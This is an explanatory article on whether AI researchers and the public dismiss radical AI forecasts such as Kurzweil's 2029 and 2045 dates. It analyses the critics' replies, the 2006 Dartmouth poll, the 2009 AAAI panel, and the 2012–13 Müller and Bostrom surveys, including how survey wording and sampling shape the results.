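# How Often AI Researchers and the Public Dismiss Radical AI Forecasts

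## Kurzweil's forecasts and what it means to dismiss them

Radical AI forecasts are claims that machines will match humans in general ability within decades and then rapidly transform the world. The best known come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who made his name with software that reads print and recognizes speech. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to hold a written conversation that human judges cannot tell from a person's. He also predicted that the "singularity" would come around 2045. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) described the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) kept both dates.

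Many people reject these forecasts, some with contempt. *i robot*, a press profile, reported that a lot of people think Kurzweil is "completely bonkers", including the biologist P. Z. Myers. Others find him interesting but think his dates are too early. This difference matters when counting doubters. Dismissal means rejecting a forecast outright, by saying it will "never" happen or is "not worth discussing". Someone who gives a later date or a low probability disagrees with Kurzweil but has not dismissed him.

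### What Kurzweil predicts, and why those years

Kurzweil's version of the Turing test is harder than a few minutes of chat. He has bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer will pass it by the end of 2029, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, by text for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to fool at least two of the judges. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

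Kurzweil thinks passing the Turing test would prove much more than skill at conversation. He writes that a machine able to pass would outdo the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this because instantly answering any maths problem would give it away. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his ideas, quotes his broadest forecast, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A reader could easily think the bet on the test is winnable but still find this broader forecast far-fetched.

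Kurzweil bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology speeds up its own progress. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each generation arrives sooner than the last, and success attracts money that speeds up progress further. In his account, progress with any single method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. But when one method flattens, engineers find another, and the S-curves join into one continuing exponential. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar kept rising as the machines went through five methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. By his count, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year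 by 2001. On this view, Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, is only the fifth method in the series.

An exponential quantity multiplies by a fixed factor in each period, while a linear one adds a fixed amount. The 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months for the computing power that a dollar buys. At that rate, a dollar buys 8 times as much after four years, 512 times as much after twelve, and about 1.07 billion times as much after forty years, or thirty doublings. If computing power had instead grown by the original amount every sixteen months, a dollar would buy 31 times as much after forty years. Kurzweil thinks most people forecast linearly without noticing, because a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line.

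Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity on projected computing capacity. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and ten billion brains at 10²⁶. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all of humanity. He did not count that as the singularity. He placed it in the mid-2040s, when he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the year's new machines to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

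An increase from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is a billionfold, or thirty doublings. To achieve this in about thirteen years, computing power per dollar must double roughly every five months. Kurzweil could assume this in 2005 because he believed that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. In 2024 he gives a doubling time of sixteen months. At that rate thirty doublings take forty years, and the same calculation gives a date in the 2070s. The newer book keeps 2045 but describes the event differently, as the moment when people who have linked their brains to computers will have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

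### The critics and the replies

The bluntest objection is that exponential growth always stops. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess discusses Kurzweil's remark that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then the same amount again in seven. Bess argues that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. He is right if each step takes half as long as the one before, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on adds up to 28, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's stated rule is that the pace doubles every decade, so the third block of progress would take about four and a half years rather than three and a half, and he says plainly that growth stays finite. Still, the rule requires a new method to appear each time an old one reaches its limit, and four past transitions are weak evidence for a law.

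A more searching objection concerns software. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who noted that many people dismiss Kurzweil "out of hand", called it the most thoughtful counter-argument he had seen. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, presents the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, copy a brain, or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought understanding was far off because of a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, so discoveries come irregularly and do not speed up.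 Copying a brain also requires understanding it, since a good scan is little use without knowing how the parts behave. AI research in 2011 seemed to Allen to be nowhere near building an equivalent from scratch, and subject to the same brake.

Kurzweil had conceded the first step ten years earlier, when he called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer criticisms of this sort. The book's answer on complexity starts from the human genome, which holds 800 million bytes, most of them repetition. Compressed, the genome comes to between 30 and 100 million bytes, and a little over half of that describes the brain at birth, which is less than the program file for Microsoft Word. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum, for instance,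 only once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times.

The genome figure limits how much information the initial design contains, but it doesn't show how long people will need to work out what the design does, since even short programs can be very hard to understand. Allen's argument also has a gap. As AI Impacts points out, knowing that progress is slow and there is far to go isn't enough to tell whether progress will reach a given point by a given year. That requires some measure of the speed and the distance, and Allen offered neither.

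Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had already made a related objection in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), arguing that trends in hardware and brain scanning do not prove that AI will succeed. Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental work, replied in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). He defended the singularity as a possibility and looked to software that modifies itself and learns language in virtual worlds, which would not have to wait for brain science. This is a version of Allen's third way. The large language models that have since changed the field were also built without a detailed theory of the brain.

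### Four things to doubt

Some of these critics doubt that human-level AI is possible at all, while others doubt the timing. One criticism Kurzweil lists is that software can never reproduce certain capacities of the brain. Allen and Greaves argued against the 2045 date, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, considered Kurzweil "a humane idealist" but thought his forecasts were much too early.

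A third doubt concerns what happens next. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". It would end in superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Kurzweil adds that scientists who think a million times faster than today's would do a century's work in an hour.

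Good's argument is separate from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which extends a long trend across many technologies, most of it the work of humans. Good's argument does not rely on a trend, but it assumes that gains in design ability outrun the growing difficulty of finding further gains. Someone who rejects that assumption can still expect human-level AI soon, but no intelligence explosion after it. Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted an "intelligence explosion", but this does not show what they thought of human-level AI.

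The last doubt is about danger, and even Kurzweil partly shares it. He expects the singularity to go well, but he wrote in 2006 that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", and in 2024 he conceded that humanity might not survive if people handle the transition badly.

Elena, a hypothetical survey respondent, thinks the brain is a physical system and sees no reason why a machine could not match it. She puts even odds on this happening by 2070. She doesn't expect explosive progress to follow, because new drugs will still need trials and new factories will still take years to build. But she worries a good deal about AI, since even a machine no cleverer than a good chemist could help someone make a poison. Elena counts as a skeptic if a survey asks whether Kurzweil is right about 2029 or 2045, as a believer if it asks whether human-level AI will ever exist, and as alarmed if it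 asks about risk. Real people hold similar mixtures of views. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the recollection of a reader who had "dismissed the Singularity group of memes" while still believing that AI was achievable and would affect the world profoundly.

### How surveys record doubt

The simplest way for a survey to measure outright dismissal is to offer "never" as an answer. Without that option, respondents who think human-level AI is impossible have to skip the question or write in an absurd year, and the pollster cannot distinguish those responses from careless ones.

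How a survey treats "never" answers also affects its summary figure. Most surveys report a median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Suppose five people answer 2035, 2045, 2060, 2150 and "never". The median is 2060, and it would be the same if the last person had answered 2200. An average can't be calculated when one answer is "never". If the pollster drops that answer, the median falls to between 2045 and 2060, which makes the group look more optimistic than it is.

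Questions about dates come in two forms. A fixed-year question names a year and asks how likely the event is by then. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, and their combined answer was 85%. A fixed-probability question names a probability, such as 50%, and asks in what year the event becomes that likely. People often give inconsistent answers to the two forms, and a difference caused by wording alone is called a framing effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, estimate that such effects amount to ten to fifteen years for a single definition of advanced AI.

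Changing the definition can matter far more. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined there as machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median date for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could take over every occupation, was 2116. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, finds the 69-year gap hard to explain, since occupations are "just bundles of tasks". Respondents may have imagined that people would still want human priests, or they may not have thought very hard. A reader who sees only the 2116 date will think the researchers much more skeptical than a reader who sees only the 2047 date.

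A low response rate, meaning that few of the people invited reply, leaves room for non-response bias, which arises when the people who reply differ from those who do not. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire and half of them think human-level AI is impossible. If 30% of the believers and only 10% of the doubters reply, the pollster gets 150 answers from believers and 50 from doubters, and reports that a quarter of the field are doubters. The error could as easily run the other way if the doubters were more eager to reply. The choice of whom to survey can also bias the results. 80,000 Hours notes that the heads of AI companies are bound to be people who believe in AI, and that Metaculus seems to attract forecasters with an unusual interest in it.

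A late median date is weak evidence of dismissal. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 may also see a fair chance of its arriving much sooner. In the 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, but the median date for a 25% chance was in the early 2030s, close to Kurzweil's own date. The medians also don't show how widely respondents' dates varied, from the near future to hundreds of years away.

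To show how optimistic his 2029 forecast seemed to the field, Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts predicted human-level machines around 2060. The 31-year gap is large, but it is a disagreement about timing, since experts who give a date of 2060 accept that such machines are possible. Recalling the reception of his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that many critics called his timeline too optimistic and some called the singularity impossible. Only the second group would answer "never" in a survey. A very low probability at a distant date, such as 1% by 2100, is close to "never", so asking for the probability by a fixed year can reveal near-dismissals that a median year hides.

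## The Dartmouth poll of 2006 and the AAAI panel of 2009

In July 2006, a poll at Dartmouth College's AI@50 conference gave AI researchers the option to answer "never". The three-day conference marked fifty years since the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and it looked back over the field and ahead to 2056. Five veterans of the 1956 workshop attended, including John McCarthy, who had coined the term. Kurzweil attended too, and the programme from Dartmouth College (2006) lists his half-hour talk on the first afternoon, "Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capability Within a Quarter Century".

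Many of those present disagreed with Kurzweil. On the day of his talk, the organizers used wireless voting devices to ask the audience for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Forty-one percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

The 2006 Dartmouth poll is weaker evidence than it looks that AI researchers dismiss human-level AI. Two in five respondents appeared to dismiss it outright, a larger share than in any other poll from this period, and both skeptics and enthusiasts have cited the result.

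### What the Dartmouth audience voted on

For years the result circulated without a sample size, and AI Impacts writes in its *AI@50 Survey* that it does not know how many people took part. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the number using figures from the conference organizers. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "never", 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 23 expected success within 50 years. Nine people, or 7%, thought it could come within 25 years, the period in Kurzweil's title.

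It is less clear who the 123 were. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that many were college students. Müller, who was there, recalls many prominent researchers, a few theoreticians and a group of graduate students whose places the US defense research agency DARPA had paid for. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* puts the number of graduate and postdoctoral students at several dozen. That is a large share of 123, but the students would distort the result only if they were much more dismissive than the older attendees, and there is no breakdown to check. The 1956 veterans were divided. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Oliver Selfridge expected computers to fall short of human level in 2056, and Trenchard More doubted that they would ever match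 human imagination.

Muehlhauser also worried that some voters may have taken "every other aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. Under that reading, someone who expects machines to do every job in the economy without being conscious could vote "never". The phrase suited the anniversary because it comes almost word for word from the 1956 workshop proposal, but it was too ambiguous for a forecast.

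Two other questions from the same day suggest that the wording mattered a great deal. Müller and Bostrom print all three sets of votes.

| Milestone | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 49% | 29% | 21% |
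| People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 46% | 40% | 14% |

The share answering "never" fell from 41% in the top row to 14% in the bottom one. Differences in who voted cannot explain the whole drop. Suppose the 110 people in the bottom row were all among the 123 in the top row. Then at most 13 of the 50 "never" voters skipped the architecture question, and at most 15 answered "never" to it. That leaves at least 22 who thought people would one day know enough about the brain to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. They may have had consciousness in mind, or thought that nobody would ever put the knowledge to use, but in either case they were not flatly denying that a machine could think.

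The "more than 50 years" votes are also hard to interpret. The median of the 123 answers falls in that group, so it was some time after 2056, but it could have been 2060 or 2500. Some of these people may have differed from Kurzweil by only a few decades. But the organizers had asked for the *earliest* date, and someone who rules out human-level AI before 2056 is more doubtful than someone who just thinks a later date is more likely.

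### Two polls of people close to the subject

Ben Goertzel had defended the possibility of a singularity in print. In March 2009 he and two colleagues surveyed a very different audience, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. According to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), they were eleven academics, six of them PhD students, along with people from companies and independent research groups, a nonprofit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

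The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. For AI that could do Nobel-quality science, the 50% date was 2045. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* explains that the meaning of "Turing test" was uncertain. Some participants asked which version to consider, and the surveyors told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one. A one-hour test is still easier than the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor.

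*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the fuller write-up of the survey, reports that every respondent gave at least some chance of reaching some of the milestones within decades. But a blogger who had talked to roboticists about these forecasts, writing in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010), counted 9 of the 21 respondents as believing that machines would never become superhumanly intelligent. If the count is right, doubt about superintelligence was common even among people who had made human-level AI their career.

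The second small poll took place at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates for its arrival were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The form offered "never" as an answer, and only two of the 35 respondents gave answers implying that such a machine was impossible.

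Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science or engineering and six in philosophy, with the rest spread across other fields. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between these groups on the topics they compared, such as who would build the machine and whether the results would be good. The respondents shared an interest in the subject, and on average they rated their earlier thinking about it as close to a minor research focus. Sandberg and Bostrom call them "an already self-selected group" and advise treating the results with great caution.

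People who think human-level AI is impossible seldom attend conferences about building it, and their absence alone can change a poll's results substantially. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. The 100 who work on AGI all think it is possible, while 40% of the other 900 think it is impossible. Even if three pollsters used the same question and got honest answers, the share answering "never" would be 0% at a conference for the AGI researchers, 40% at a conference for everyone else, and 36% across the whole field.

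The two polls asked different questions, so the difference in audience cannot explain all of the gap between the 41% who answered "never" at Dartmouth and the 6% at Oxford. A machine could meet Oxford's definition of human-level AI without being conscious. The closest Dartmouth question may be the one on brain architecture, where 14% voted "never", and with samples this small, the difference between 14% and 6% could easily be due to chance. The choice of audience probably had more effect on the predicted dates. Only 19% of the Dartmouth voters expected success by 2056 on the main question, whereas more than half of the Oxford respondents thought human-level AI was at least as likely as not by then.

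Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their results "concur" with the Dartmouth poll, because both showed that significant numbers of informed people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. The blogger called this "simply without merit", since 82% of the Dartmouth voters thought such AI was either impossible or more than fifty years off. The blogger is right that the two polls disagree. The 23 of 123 Dartmouth voters who expected human-level AI within fifty years may be a significant number, but they were a small minority, while most of those polled at AGI-09 expected it that soon. The 82% figure has a problem too, because it combines people who might have said 2060 with people who said "never".

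### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, began examining the radical forecasts in 2008. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Both had spoken at AI@50.

Horvitz convened the panel partly in response to a public argument about AI, and he had Kurzweil and his followers in mind. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said that the AAAI would have had to make some kind of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and the number of people worried about intelligent machines. He also said that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry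 the faithful up to heaven.

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the chairs. They were eminent researchers, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford; the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden; and Barbara Grosz of Harvard. Oren Etzioni, who later ran his own survey on superintelligence, was also a member, but Kurzweil and Goertzel were not.

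The members split into three groups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the group on the pace of progress and the control of intelligent machines. Milind Tambe's group covered nearer-term disruption, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, nineteen of the members met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for gene splicing. But they limited the comparison because the biologists had halted some of their experiments and needed rules urgently, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its researchers found somewhat disappointing.

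### What the chairs reported

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published that August, begins with the panel's enthusiasm for what AI would do for medicine, transport, education and science. On popular expectations, the chairs cite Kurzweil's writings as perhaps the best expression of the "utopian perspective" and contrast them with novels and films about robots that escape human control. They write that the panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". Its members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

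These doubts concern the dangers of human-level AI and what would follow it, not whether or when it would arrive. AAAI had asked the panel to consider that prospect, but the interim report gives no date or probability for it, so we can't tell whether the typical panelist would have voted "never" at Dartmouth or given 2050 at Oxford. The chairs also didn't publish a count of who agreed, so "overall" could mean 24 of the 25 members, or 15. Another AAAI panel, which looked at the future of the field in 2025, did survey researchers.

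The group on pace and control wanted scientists to tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why researchers felt comfortable. It hoped to turn public attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. This went further than expressing doubt, because it treated the matter as settled enough to teach.

The panel's requests for research suggest less certainty. Its members agreed that more work should go into understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave, to minimize surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish several kinds of accelerating intelligence, so that people could judge how likely and how dangerous each one was. Asking for a better definition fits awkwardly with the panel's judgment that such an event was unlikely. Even if every version described so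 far looked implausible to the panelists, and better definitions would let them say so more exactly, their judgment was still an impression that later research might justify.

For the shorter term, the panel recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on passing control smoothly between a machine and a person. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims over long periods, though the chairs knew of no such case. The group on ethics and law discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm and how people would respond to machines that appear to have feelings.

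In July, The New York Times gave a rather different impression of the same meeting, describing a group of scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating limits on research. Further down, the article reported that the scientists generally discounted the idea of highly centralized superintelligences and thought that machines like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, were a long way off. Tom Mitchell told the paper that he had gone in thinking Kurzweil's predictions were "far off" and that the meeting had changed his thinking, but the issue he now wanted to speak out about was the amount of data that companies and governments collect on people's lives.

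### The missing rationale

The most serious complaint about the interim report is that the panel chairs proposed "sharing the rationale" for their comfort and then did not share it. They name the intelligence explosion and say that the panel reviewed earlier writing about it, but they do not explain where Good's argument goes wrong. The planned final report might have contained the reasons, but AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' report and slides from a one-hour briefing at a conference in July 2009. *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reprinted the text three years later in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, still as an interim report.

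One reader wrote to McAllester, who headed the group on pace and control, to ask whether anyone had made progress on sharing the rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording. He himself thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and said he was trying his hardest to bring one about.

McAllester, who led the panel's work on the intelligence explosion, had said much the same in public. Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, a post on a computational complexity blog, recounts a conversation in which McAllester predicted that people would first be able to converse easily with computers. An intelligence explosion, which he called the chain reaction, would come later. He would not commit to a date, but he thought a singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. The programme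 from IJCAI (2009), the conference that hosted the July briefing, lists six panelists alongside the chairs, and McAllester is not among them.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, disagreed completely with McAllester. He believed that "we'll never see a Singularity", on the grounds that the human mind has a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that computers can never have. This is dismissal in the strict sense. Several of his readers asked him to say what computers could not do, and one compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. The exchange was short and inconclusive. The two men disagreed about whether people are a kind of computer, which McAllester assumed and Fortnow denied. The AAAI panelists may have had different reasons for their doubts, such as the slow pace of research.

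McAllester's dissent does not prove that the chairs misreported the panel, since they wrote of "overall" skepticism and he confirmed that the wording had wide support. He thought the wider field was skeptical too. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, quotes McAllester's own blog: "Most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence." He considered it more rational to admit that nobody could predict the date, and he liked to repeat McCarthy's estimate of between five and five hundred years. His remark about most academics is only one insider's impression, but he had no wish to exaggerate his opponents' numbers, and the remark fits the Dartmouth vote better than it fits the Oxford poll.

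### What the panelists did next

Horvitz was less dismissive than his Rapture remark suggests. He told one interviewer that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when then asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed feelings.

By 2014 Horvitz wanted to continue the inquiry for a century. He traces the new study to the AAAI panel, whose subjects he had found too large for a single meeting (Horvitz 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Stanford University agreed to host the study. Every five years a new group of experts would spend about a year assessing AI and its effects on people, and a standing committee would keep the records and choose the topics. Barbara Grosz, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired the committee (Grosz 2015,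 *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*).

Horvitz's list of topics includes the loss of control of AI systems and the rise of a dangerous superintelligence. In 2009 the panel had proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Now he asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?", and what research would help to prevent them. But he still expected the harm from delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised, and he worried that premature fear might slow valuable research. He thought studies could calm people by showing that the outcomes they feared were infeasible, though he allowed that the studies might instead point to precautions worth taking.

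Selman's views shifted further. When Müller and Bostrom polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, he commented that recent successes such as self-driving cars were "both exciting and somewhat concerning" (PT-AI, *Questionnaire Experts Comments*). In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the mood in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside the field and seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. The main cause he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work.

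In 2015 Selman, Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich, another member of the 2009 panel and by then AAAI's president, signed an open letter calling for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want. This resembled the panel's own call for work on verifying how complex systems behave, so they could sign the letter without accepting Kurzweil's dates or Good's intelligence explosion. Other panelists stayed openly skeptical. Ng, who had gone on to build AI systems at Google and Baidu, became one of the researchers journalists quoted most often against fears of superintelligence.

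## Two rival polls: Müller and Bostrom in 2012–13, Etzioni in 2016

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers then working at Oxford, sent the same short questionnaire to four groups of people who studied AI. They thought earlier polls, including the Dartmouth vote and Bostrom's own poll at the Winter Intelligence conference, had used small samples of rather particular audiences. They also wanted figures for Bostrom's next book, *Superintelligence*. The book annoyed Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel who had gone on to run the Allen Institute for AI. He blamed it for much of the news coverage of long-term dangers from AI, and in 2016 he responded with his own poll.

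The two polls' results are compatible, although Etzioni presented his as a refutation of the earlier one. The dispute that followed was mostly about what can be inferred about people's fears from their prediction that advanced AI is far off.

### Four groups and a new term

The four groups had little in common. PT-AI was 88 people registered for a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organized in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many distrusted large claims about AI. The AGI group was 111 people who had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, most of them committed to building general AI. EETN is the Greek association for AI, with about 250 members, all published researchers. TOP100 was the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

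People who belonged to more than one group received the questionnaire only once, but their answers counted in each of their groups, so the 170 replies came from slightly fewer than 170 people. Of these replies, 107 were from computer scientists and 20 from philosophers. Respondents rated their own expertise on the poll's questions at 5.85 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term they coined to avoid ones such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. This is a lower bar than in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where HLMI had to outperform people at every task. The definition is also vaguer, and they later wished they had specified whether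 "most" meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in.

Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000, or tick "never". They also answered two questions on the assumption that HLMI would exist at some point. In the first, they estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. In the second, they gave the chances that the long-run effect on humanity would be good, neutral or bad.

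| Group | Replies (response rate) | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
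| All | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The last column adds together two averages, and the other forecasts are medians.

### What the answers were

The paper's abstract reports even odds of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Replies from the AGI conferences, which made up 72 of the 170, strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), but none of the most-cited researchers, the TOP100 group, did.

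The TOP100 figures are therefore better evidence about AI researchers than the combined ones. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, reviewed the surveys available at the time and found fault with every sample except the TOP100 group. Some surveys had polled mostly people who were not AI scientists, others had polled enthusiasts, and others had polled whoever happened to be at a conference. The TOP100 group was still only 29 people, and their dates for even odds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 110 years.

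These 29 respondents did not dismiss human-level AI, and most did not dismiss Kurzweil's date of 2029 for it. Their median answer gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024, five years earlier. They were not agreeing with Kurzweil either, because HLMI is a lower bar than his. It only has to do most jobs as well as a typical worker, while his machine can do everything any human can do, which is far more.

They were less sure about what would follow HLMI. The median TOP100 respondent gave a 5% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. The AGI group's figures were 15% and 90%. The abstract states that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, which fits the AGI group, but the highly cited researchers in the TOP100 group typically gave it even odds.

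The finding that attracted the most attention was a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad", the latter meaning an existential catastrophe. Each respondent divided 100% among five possible outcomes, and this figure is the average amount they gave to the two bad ones. It is easily misread as the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. The PT-AI and AGI groups gave the two bad outcomes about 35%. The two groups made up mainly of technical researchers gave them about 20%, including 6% to 8% for catastrophe.

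These answers also depend on the assumption that HLMI will exist. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI* complained that the experts might as well have been discussing an alien invasion, because the machine was "simply posited as a given in the question". The complaint is fair up to a point, since someone who thought HLMI had a 5% chance of ever existing could still say that it would probably end badly. The paper's conclusion also mistakenly attaches the 31% figure to the development of superintelligence. The question asked about the long-run effect of HLMI, which some respondents may have thought would never lead to superintelligence.

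### Counting "never"

Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven (4.1%) for a 50% chance, and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Only the two who ticked it for a 10% chance clearly dismissed HLMI, because they put the chance of it ever arriving below 10%. The seven thought it more likely than not that HLMI would never arrive. The 28 were not necessarily skeptics, since someone who thinks HLMI has an 85% chance of eventually arriving would also tick "never" for 90%.

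Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, this makes little difference to the date for even odds, but it matters for the 90% date. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any date would move the 90% median past about 60% of the dated answers, making it later than 2075.

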